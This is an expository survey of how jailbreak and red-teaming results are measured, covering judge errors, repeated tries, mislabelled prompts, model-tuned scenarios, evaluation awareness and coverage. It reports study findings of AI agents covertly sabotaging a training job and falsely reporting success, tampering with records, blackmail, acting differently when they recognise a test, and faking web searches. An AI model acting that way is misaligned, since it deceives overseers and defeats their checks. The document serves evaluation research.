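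If extra tries raise the success rate of any attack, a fair baseline for a new jailbreak is the plain request, repeated equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with highly random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable because they come from different judges, though they expect the judges to agree in most cases.

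Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) later varied the number of tries directly in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, testing two attacks on the small model Vicuna 7B with 50 requests. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of them with up to 25 replies, and one that wraps the request in science fiction succeeded on 32% with one reply. When both could use up to five replies, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fiction attack rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

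Studies can use the same term for success rates that they count differently. In some studies, a "Top-1" rate is the share of goals on which at least one of several attack templates works. In others, it is the success rate of the single best template. If ten templates each work on a different tenth of the goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

### Harmful requests that aren't harmful

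Even with the same counting rule, a rate can mislead if the requests don't represent the goals. The comparison of jailbreak methods used 160 requests covering 16 kinds of forbidden use, ten for each. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with 80% to 94% in a few categories. Either the models were very unsafe or the requests were not very harmful, so Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests. One of the "adult content" requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

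They compared each of the ten "political activities" items with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one item, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. Many of the items are questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as produce a large number of posts for a campaign, without naming a candidate or an issue. Meta's Llama 3 responded to the item about posts with a request for more details. It refused the only item that was a clear violation, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

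The original study reported that jailbreaks in this category had their highest success rate, over 80%, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. That is weak evidence about political misuse if only one item in ten clearly asks for it. The critics' classification is a judgment, and other readers might move some of the borderline items, but the two acceptable ones are enough to distort the score. If the judge counts every helpful answer as a successful jailbreak, the success rate is 20% for a model that correctly answers those two and refuses the other eight.

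Labels can be wrong in the other direction too. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset that marks each prompt as harmful or safe. They changed 12.3% of the prompts from harmful to safe and 15.2% from safe to harmful. These errors nearly cancel in the totals but not in a test, because a model loses marks for refusing a harmful prompt labelled "safe". People changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise their purpose, from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of ordinary ones. Red-teaming software mostly produces adversarial prompts.

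Comparisons between categories need an extra check, since a model may fail more often on hate speech than on adult content only because the hate speech items are harder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. They accept the comparison if the items in each category follow the distribution of real users' requests, because the rates then measure how often the model misbehaves with real users in each category.

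### How judge errors change a rate

Suppose the goals and the counting rule match, with one try per goal, and let α be the true probability of success. The judge can record a success in two ways. The attack may have succeeded and the judge noticed, which has probability TPR × α, where the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches. Or the attack may have failed and the judge flagged the reply anyway, which has probability FPR × (1 − α), where the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuccessful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The expected success rate is the sum:

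E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally safe models can get different scores from a judge that is equally accurate on both:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's true positive rate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
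| Expected success rate | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each model, but it is more likely to label a reply harmful when it comes from model A. If its error rates were the same for both models, the ranking would stay the same, and the measured gap would equal the true gap multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With rates of 0.90 and 0.30, a true difference of ten points would appear as six.

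In practice, judges' error rates differ between the models they assess. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often misclassified an unusual but safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. In the same study, a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet according to a ChatGPT judge.

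Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, looked for the causes of such reversals by giving identical replies to eight judges. The replies came from two old Llama models under GCG attack, with 520 from each, and one of the researchers labelled them all by hand. Six judges put the two models within a point of each other, as the human labels did. The other two disagreed about which model was safer:

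| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, and 14 of those were replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation scores the reply without the request, and it wrongly flagged many refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The missed misinformation cases partly reflect disagreement about the success criterion, since judges can differ over whether an obviously absurd fake news story counts as harm. After correction for the number of comparisons, only OpenAI Moderation's gap remained statistically significant.

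Wan and colleagues separate two questions that judges tend to conflate: whether the model did what the request asked, and whether the result could hurt anyone. HarmBench counts incompetent attempts as successes, so its success rate mainly measures compliance. Measuring either one can be reasonable, but few researchers say which they chose. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on the judge model instead.

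### False alarms over many tries

Judge errors distort the success rate more when one success in many tries counts as a successful attack. Suppose a model never produces a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If these errors are independent, the probability that the judge flags at least one reply in 392 tries is 0.98. A prompt that really works 1% of the time would give the same figure, so a tester who has only the success rate can't tell whether any of the flagged replies were harmful.

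Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests, 100 times each, to Llama 2 7B. A judge that looks only for stock refusal phrases found at least one success for every request. A trained classifier found at least one for 80% of the requests, and a language model with a detailed rubric did so for 50%. One of the researchers read the replies without fixed criteria and put the figure at about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Still, none of the three judges recorded any success with one try per request, so the repeated tries probably exposed real failures.

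This result casts doubt on the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues obtained by repeating plain requests. Their judge came from the Generation Exploitation study, which also supplied the classifier that gave 80% where a human reader found about 42%. They also used a much more random setting, which makes incoherent replies more likely, and their 160 requests included the dating-app and campaign questions. The true rate for harmful requests could be well below 83%. The published 88% may be too high for similar reasons. The recommendation to test new jailbreaks against repeated plain requests doesn't depend on either figure.

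*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined false alarms on a larger scale. Its researchers attacked four open models in five ways and had people label 6,642 of the replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them (22%). In one comparison, an attack that samples up to 10,000 replies per request had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

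The title refers to the accuracy of four other judges on these replies, which averaged only slightly better than chance. This figure overstates judge error in ordinary use, because one judge had already counted every reply in the sample as a success, rightly or wrongly. Most replies to harmful requests are plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The paper also proposes a set of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, averaging 70% accuracy. Using this set would reduce judge error, but it would also change the distribution of goals by dropping the kinds of harm that are hard to recognise.

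### Correcting for the judge

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a sample of replies that people have labelled. For the two models in the table, the correction gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, which both equal the correct value of 0.50.

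The correction needs separate error rates for each model. If the tester measures them only on model A and applies them to both, model B's corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or about 0.27, and the false gap between the models grows from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same problem in real data, though from exam questions rather than safety tests. On biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Correcting with shared error rates made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. The paper advises testers to measure TPR − FPR for each model first and to distrust any corrected score if that difference is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every other error.

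Some testers only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. For this purpose, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the score. If the limit on the true rate is 5% and the judge has the same error rates as for model A, the limit on the judged rate is 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 33%. The paper also estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled sample.

When a judge scores an AI agent, it reads a long record of actions, and its errors can depend on what the record contains. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore advises correcting a score only when the labelled sample covers that agent, and otherwise reporting a range. Human labels for every model and attack are expensive. Bloom's developers, for example, compared their judges with human scores on 40 transcripts in total, far too few to estimate error rates for each of 16 models.

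### Noise in the rest of the pipeline

Choices that few papers report can introduce error, in addition to the goals, tries and judge. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found this in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, which followed the whole process from dataset to verdict. They ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench requests, varying details such as the model's numerical precision and the conversation format. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across setups that a careful researcher might use, though with 100 requests, chance could explain some of that spread. Without a system prompt, the rate was 47%. In another test, on Llama 2, failing to account for one invisible space at the start of the reply cut GCG's success rate from 91% to 63%.

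Attacks like GCG can also make some models look more robust than they are. These attacks search for text that makes the model begin its reply with a stock phrase of agreement, and a model that normally agrees in different words is harder to push into that phrase.

Beyer and colleagues also compared two popular judges on more than five million replies from 25 models under ten attacks. One judge was consistently stricter. The difference was a problem because it varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models.

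Their clearest example is a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automatic judge rated 87.5% of o1's replies and 78.9% of Claude's as safe, a difference that chance would produce about four times in 1,000. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the judge caught every real failure, it wrongly flagged about 5% of o1's safe replies and 12% of Claude's. The automatic scores are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart. They also note that larger internal tests still supported the study's overall conclusions.

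They recommend matching attacks by effort, reporting results from several judges and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. They also give the case against their own position, which is that small datasets let university researchers test ideas they couldn't otherwise afford to, that no definition of harm will settle every case, and that image generation improved quickly despite poor measures of quality. The last point is a good reason to expect researchers to keep finding better attacks and defences. But it is little help in deciding which of two models is safer, because a field can progress on average even when many individual comparisons are wrong.

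### What static sets share with generated items

Most of these problems also affect static datasets. The 160 requests that included the dating-app question, for example, were a fixed list. RealToxicityPrompts counts an item as failed if any of 25 continuations is toxic enough. This is the same counting rule used for repeated jailbreaks, and it accumulates false alarms in the same way. Any test with free-text replies needs a judge, and the system prompt affects the results no matter who wrote the items.

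The first problem automated generation adds is that the effort put into a search can vary. With a static set, the tester only has to fix the number of replies per item, but a search also involves choosing how many steps to run, how many starting points to use and often a second model. These choices are all part of the conditions in the threat model, and they can differ between two tests that use the same number of replies.

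A search guided by a judge also collects the judge's mistakes, so the judge's false positive rate will be higher on the replies the search selects than on ordinary replies. Static datasets avoid this problem if their makers choose the items before seeing any replies, but not if they keep only successful attacks. Beyer and colleagues suggest separating attacks that test many candidates from those that test one. Nguyen and colleagues add that, where possible, the judge that guides the search should not also do the final scoring.

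The third problem is that rewriting can change the request, as with ALI-Agent's scenarios, and a success then no longer counts towards the original goal. A person has to check a fixed list only once, but a generator's output after every run.

Two models' success rates can be comparable even when each model gets different generated prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where the English and French tests need different prompts but the same definition of toxic speech. Using identical prompts can still be unfair, since one model may have seen them in training. A tester who generates new prompts for each model can defend the comparison by keeping the goals, the success criterion and the attacker's resources the same, and by measuring the judge's errors on each model's replies.

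### When one failure is enough

Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply these requirements to all red-teaming. They accept that much of it serves as an "existence proof", producing examples of bad behaviour and uncovering problems nobody had thought of. A red team that wants to show that a chatbot *can* endorse a user's delusions needs only one conversation in which the chatbot does so. The team can search however it likes, without a distribution of goals or a matched number of tries.

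It still needs to check that the conversation shows a real failure. That is much easier than estimating a judge's error rates, because a person can read the one reply that matters. An automatic verdict is a poor substitute for that reading, since people rejected 78% of the flagged replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

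## Items tuned to one model and items that models recognise as tests

A red team that finds a real failure often keeps the prompt and tries it on other models. A test made of such prompts is harder for the model they were found on than for any other. Generated items can also mislead because a model may recognise an artificial scenario as a test and behave differently.

### Two equally honest chatbots

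Suppose chatbots A and B each flatter the user on a random 10% of requests for feedback. A tester sends 1,000 requests to A and keeps the 100 on which it flattered. A scores 0% on this set by construction. B's failures are independent of A's, so B flatters on about ten of the 100 and scores about 90%. On the full 1,000 requests, both would have scored 90%.

Real models share many weaknesses, which narrows the gap. If B failed on half of the requests that A failed on, B would score 50% and A would still score 0%.

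Collecting new replies from A removes the part of the gap that comes from luck. If A had the same 10% chance of flattering on every request, its new score would be about 90%. If A always flatters on the same 100 requests, its score would still be 0%. If half of the 100 are reliable failures and the rest were bad luck, its score would be a little under 50%. The new score is a fair measure of A on these requests, but they are still A's weak points and not B's.

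Another remedy is to select items using a pool of models. If the tester keeps every request on which A or B flattered, the set has about 190 requests and both chatbots score 47%. That is fair to A and B, but an equally honest newcomer would score 90%. With ten such chatbots in the pool, each member would score 85%, much closer to the newcomer. But the set would then keep about 651 of the 1,000 requests, so the selection would hardly make the test harder. Keeping only requests that most of the pool fails would make it harder, but the test would miss weaknesses that only one model has. *Jailbreak Distillation* instead left the pool out of the comparison.

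The tester can also run one fixed procedure separately against each model and count failures per attempt, which gives 10% for both A and B. Bloom works this way. Each model then faces different items, so chance differences between suites add noise. GETA also writes items for each model, but it corrects for their difficulty. The procedure can also favour one model. In Bloom's test of self-preferential bias, Gupta and colleagues took the example transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4, although the resulting scenarios worked on the other Claude models too. For exact comparisons, Bloom can also send every model identical single-turn prompts.

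OpenAI has compared its Challenging Prompts, which are real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, with a random sample of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, examines 13 cases in which the rate of some misbehaviour in ChatGPT changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Results on the Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, about as many as expected by chance. Replaying the random sample with the new model predicted it in 12. The Challenging Prompts are unusual in other ways too, so their origin in earlier models' failures may not fully explain why they predicted less well.

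### The same problem in older language tests

Researchers found this bias years ago in tests of language understanding. By 2021 models had nearly saturated many of these tests, and one way to make a test harder was to remove the examples that were easy for an "adversary" model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried this with 18 adversaries on four datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. The filtering algorithm trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's numerical representation of the examples, drops the examples that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats.

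On one dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45% (guessing would give about 33%). The ranking of the models also depended on the adversary. Some of this variation is noise, because the scores were so close that a few answers could change a model's rank. But almost every model fell several places on the set filtered with its own base model, and none rose.

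People who write examples to fool a model produce a similar bias. On one such dataset, the model the writers had tried to fool scored well below chance, while most others scored at about chance.

The filter also favoured examples whose labels people disagreed about. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. In a test of values, the same filter would tend to keep items with a doubtful scoring rule. Selecting against a pool of adversaries might be less unfair to any one of them, but it would require far more resources and leave the disputed labels in. Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard the set is.

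### Scenarios refined against particular models

The problem arose again when researchers began refining long scenarios by trial and error. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious misconduct by AI agents. They warn that their scenarios often contain details tailored to the models they tested while refining them, and that a low rate of misconduct in another model may only mean that they had not found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

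In one scenario, an AI research assistant must run a training job it has objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly, for example by replacing a data file with zeros and reporting success. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, once in 20 runs. The researchers had developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the gap between Gemini and the models they had not worked on may be exaggerated. However, Opus 4.5 interfered openly in eight runs and never covertly, so tailoring a scenario to a model is not enough to produce covert sabotage.

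A fraud scenario shows even more clearly that iteration does not always make a test hardest for the model it was developed on. Much of the scenario's development was done against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 tampered with company records in two of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 and Grok 4.3 in 19. Tailoring is therefore unlikely to explain the high rates for DeepSeek V4 and Grok 4.3.

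The choice of subject can also favour some models. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses, on ethical grounds, to help with surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI models. The judges had to label each transcript by whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed its operator's instructions. When told that training would remove the behaviour in transcripts labelled non-compliant, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 11.1% of the time. These subjects may influence Claude models more, and the researchers did not search equally for subjects that might influence GPT-5.5.

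A comparison within one model is safer. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that training would penalise the compliant label, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts and the judge were the same, so the selection cannot explain the fall, although it probably affects the size of the fall. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs per model are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models. They call for fixed, shared scenarios that favour no developer.

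### How often models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers measure it by counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted, asking the model directly, or examining its internal activity.

Unprompted remarks give a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test and say nothing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests and treated the result as a lower bound. In Bloom's four main tests, only four of 16 models (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4) showed recurring awareness. The other 12 may have been unaware or silent. In the test of delusional sycophancy, Gupta and colleagues gave the models no room to reason before replying, which left them fewer places to mention a suspicion.

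Direct questions produce much higher figures. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a real need. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random ordinary one ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would give 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

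Williams and colleagues found an even sharper division with GPT-5.2, which classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seems to have based most of these judgements on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The tests and ordinary conversations in *EvalDetectBench* are harder to tell apart, partly because the ordinary conversations include coding sessions and 20 exchanges from Anthropic's human red-teamers, which are arguably tests.

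Asking a model whether a transcript is a test may itself make the model suspicious. Li and colleagues chose their measure because it doesn't change if the question makes every transcript seem more test-like by the same amount, but they accept that the effect may be uneven. Instead of asking the model, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifier marked between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four sets of deception tests as test-like. The set with the lowest figure had short items that resembled real situations.

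### Generated, hand-written and real conversations

Models take generated scenarios for tests more often than they do real conversations, but there is no good evidence that they recognise generated scenarios more easily than hand-written tests. Petri's generated audits were the least recognisable of the 13 benchmarks in *EvalDetectBench*. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 took 91% of them for tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro 97% and GPT-5.4 62%, averaged over the questions each model answered. Many of the other benchmarks are exams or coding problems with telltale formats, so Petri's audits may be harder to recognise because they are conversations rather than because they are generated.

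*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses the *realism win rate* to compare audits with real use. This is the share of pairs in which a judge model, shown an audit and a real conversation side by side, mistakes the real conversation for the audit. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge cannot tell them apart. Ordinary Petri audits of coding agents had a win rate of 4.6%. The auditor had to invent the system prompt, the tools and the code, which can leave contrived events and inconsistencies in the scenario, according to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026).

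### Does recognition change behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from altering a model's internal activity. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its rate of blackmail in an older scenario from 0% to about 7%. The intervention may also have changed other things in the model, but the result suggests that the original 0% was too low. OpenAI also says that models' awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results, citing Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3.

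Comparisons between conversations are less clear. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 runs of the training scenario. It sabotaged the job covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference that could easily be chance. Awareness of a test could also make behaviour worse, since a model that treats the scenario as unreal may treat misbehaviour as harmless.

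More realistic audits do not always change the result. When Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code, the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The judge could still identify most of the audits, so a model that misbehaves only when it is nearly certain it is in real use might have behaved the same way in the original and the more realistic audits.

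A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a good result hard to use, even without proof that the awareness changed its behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, which says that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in early versions of the model. But the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo did not think its tests provided much evidence.

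### Making scenarios more realistic

Petri 2.0 has a realism filter that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. The filter is meant to remove accidental clues, such as a tool that gives inconsistent results, but keep features that the test needs, such as access to secret information. Anthropic found that the filter and better-written seed instructions together reduced Claude models' expressed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The filter alone reduced it by 37.2%.

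Models can sometimes recognise a test from the situation itself. Kissane and colleagues studied a scenario in which a model could prevent its own shutdown, and found that using real prompts and tools left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and tools to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) refine every message the auditor sends. The auditor drafts four versions, a copy of the target model criticises each one, and the auditor revises them. The copy then compares the revised versions in pairs and chooses the one that looks most like real use.

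| Target model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, refined messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Longer audits using a similar amount of computing found more severe misconduct but produced less realistic conversations. A red team looking for any failure would therefore do better with longer audits, while a tester worried that a model is behaving well because it is being tested would prefer the refined messages.

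### How filtering changes what the test measures

A filter that removes items resembling tests can also remove real user behaviour. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. A filter based on these choices would discard much of what malicious users send, and the remaining items would make a model look safer than it is.

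Rewriting items can also change the behaviour under test. In Petri 2.0, opportunities for misconduct came later and among more routine material, and Anthropic found that some models missed them. A lower rate of misconduct could then mean that a model had overlooked the opportunities rather than resisted them.

The refined audits of Ahlqvist and colleagues followed their seed instructions less closely. Refinement raised misconduct severity scores for the two Claude models and Gemini but lowered them for GPT-5.5. The refined conversations were longer and less blunt, and the Claude models more often gave in when a sympathetic user pushed back once. GPT-5.5's original scores had come largely from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator when it found wrongdoing and could reach nobody in charge. The refined audits were more realistic and rarely created such emergencies. GPT-5.5's lower score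 may be a better guide to ordinary use, but it provides little information about how the model would act in an emergency.

This method also reintroduces selection against a target, because each model's criticisms help determine its own test items. GPT-5.5 was a poor critic. Only about 9% of its criticisms took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, and its audits drifted furthest from their instructions. Using Opus 4.8 as the critic for GPT-5.5's audits corrected the drift. Using the same critic for every target would also remove one difference between the suites.

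Filtering finished conversations is no safer, because it can bias the measured rate. Gupta and colleagues removed conversations in which Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested or the scenario was unrealistic or invalid, and the rate of self-preferential bias rose slightly. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 20 of 100 conversations. It voices suspicion in 30 of the 100, and flatters in three of those 30. Dropping the 30 raises the rate from 20% to 24% (17 of 70). The higher rate is the better estimate if suspicion made the chatbot more honest. But if the 30 scenarios were just clumsy and gave it little reason to flatter, the remaining ones tempt it more, on average, than the tester intended. Reporting both rates and the number of conversations dropped shows readers how much the filter changed the result.

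Testers can often keep models from recognising a test by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues cut off a past ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. Outside researchers rarely have such records, though. When Williams and colleagues used an older public collection of chats instead, the average error in their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

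## Coverage and what a clean result proves

A tester sometimes runs hundreds of prompts against a model and finds no failures. How reassuring that is depends on what the prompts covered and on how much independent evidence they provide.

Good coverage can mean three things. *Taxonomy coverage* is the share of a list of risks or values that the items test. *Prompt coverage* is how much of the range of possible prompts the items span, including different wordings of the same request. *Use coverage* is how well the items match the situations in which people use the model. A flattery test with one item for each of the 40 combinations of work and manner described earlier has complete taxonomy coverage but poor prompt coverage, because each combination has only one wording. Its use coverage is also poor if most users ask about business plans, which make up an eighth of the items.

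### Counting categories

The simplest measure of taxonomy coverage is the share of listed categories that contain at least one prompt. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to 154 cells, formed by combining 14 kinds of risk with 11 styles of attack. Classifiers assign each finished prompt to a cell, which is safer than assuming, as Rainbow Teaming does, that the generator followed its instructions.

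A count of categories doesn't show how evenly the failures are spread across them. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes a red-teaming system for AI agents, also reports the Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two failures drawn at random belong to different categories. If 200 failures fall evenly into five categories, the index is about 0.80. If 160 fall into one category and ten into each of the others, the count is still five, but the index is only about 0.35.

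To interpret a clean result, the tester has to count attempts rather than failures. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count a category as covered only if at least one prompt produces a failure in it. On that measure, a test that finds no failures has zero coverage, however thorough it was. *CART* (2026) uses a matrix of risks and nine model capabilities partly to find combinations that nobody has tested. For example, a tester may have tried prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model reads) in English but not in other languages.

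Two tests can use the same name for a category and still measure different things, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell found for privacy, political campaigning and hate.

### Risks missing from the list

Complete taxonomy coverage means little if the list itself is incomplete. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk each can detect:

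| What the benchmark can detect | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Predefined risks with predetermined triggers | 170 (81%) |
| New examples of known risks | 33 (16%) |
| Problems known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely tested as safety risks | 5 (2%) |
| Risks that nobody had anticipated | 2 (1%) |

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they leave out. The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

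Most automated red-teaming belongs in the second row, because it fills in a list that people have already drawn up. Even a generator with no list can find only the failures its judge scores. If the judge scores only toxicity, the search will never report flattery. Wei and colleagues report 12 "novel attack patterns", but they measure novelty by distance from known prompts, and all 12 fall within six categories they had fixed in advance.

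Generated items have occasionally revealed something unexpected. The collection of model-written evaluations by Perez, Ringer and colleagues, one of the two benchmarks in the last row, showed that some behaviours became more common in larger models. But the researchers had chosen which behaviours to test.

An open-ended reading of the replies may matter more for discovery than how the prompts were made. When Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations with a new model, they also had an automated auditor search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They report that this audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, before the release of GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but the test was retrospective and covered a single, fairly common behaviour.

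Developers often plan to look only for the kinds of risk they have already listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 10% for internal open-ended red-teaming, because the framework proposed to look for speculative risks only within predetermined categories of harmful, biased or disallowed output.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail scoring. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A pass-or-fail test of flattery would score calling a dull poem "lovely" the same as encouraging someone to put their savings into a hopeless business.

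### Distances between prompts

Researchers usually measure prompt coverage with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, calculate two scores from the distances between embeddings. Their coverage score is the share of an existing benchmark's prompts that have a generated prompt within a chosen distance. Their novelty score is the share of generated prompts that have no benchmark prompt within that distance. Both scores give more weight to isolated prompts, so a cluster of near-copies can't dominate either score.

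Their system, POLARIS, converts 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents into logical rules. It links the rules in a graph, and a language model writes requests based on random paths through the graph. The system produced at least one request for every policy clause, so its taxonomy coverage was 100%. Its prompt coverage depends on the distance that counts as close:

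| Maximum distance | Coverage of HarmBench | Coverage of SOS-Bench | Novelty relative to HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% | 9% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 54% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 95% | 35% |

The same generated prompts cover either almost none or almost all of SOS-Bench, a set of requests from specialised fields, depending on how close two prompts must be to count as a match. To choose that threshold, someone would have to read pairs of prompts and decide at what distance they stop testing the same thing. A looser threshold raises coverage and lowers novelty, so anyone who claims both should measure them with the same threshold.

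The Vendi score does not use a threshold. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), a paper about search algorithms in general, describes it as the effective number of distinct behaviours in a set. A set of 100 prompts with 20 copies each of five completely different prompts would score 5. The score still depends on how the researcher measures similarity.

A set of test items can score well on variety and still miss most of the risks. Wei and colleagues ran their search on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with and without a requirement to reach most of their six categories. Without the requirement, the search found 44 failures instead of 47, and its diversity score fell only from 0.81 to 0.78, but the failures came from two categories instead of six. This is one small study, but the result is plausible because prompts about a single risk can differ greatly in vocabulary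 and setting. Wang and colleagues also warn that distance between embeddings doesn't guarantee variety in risks or styles.

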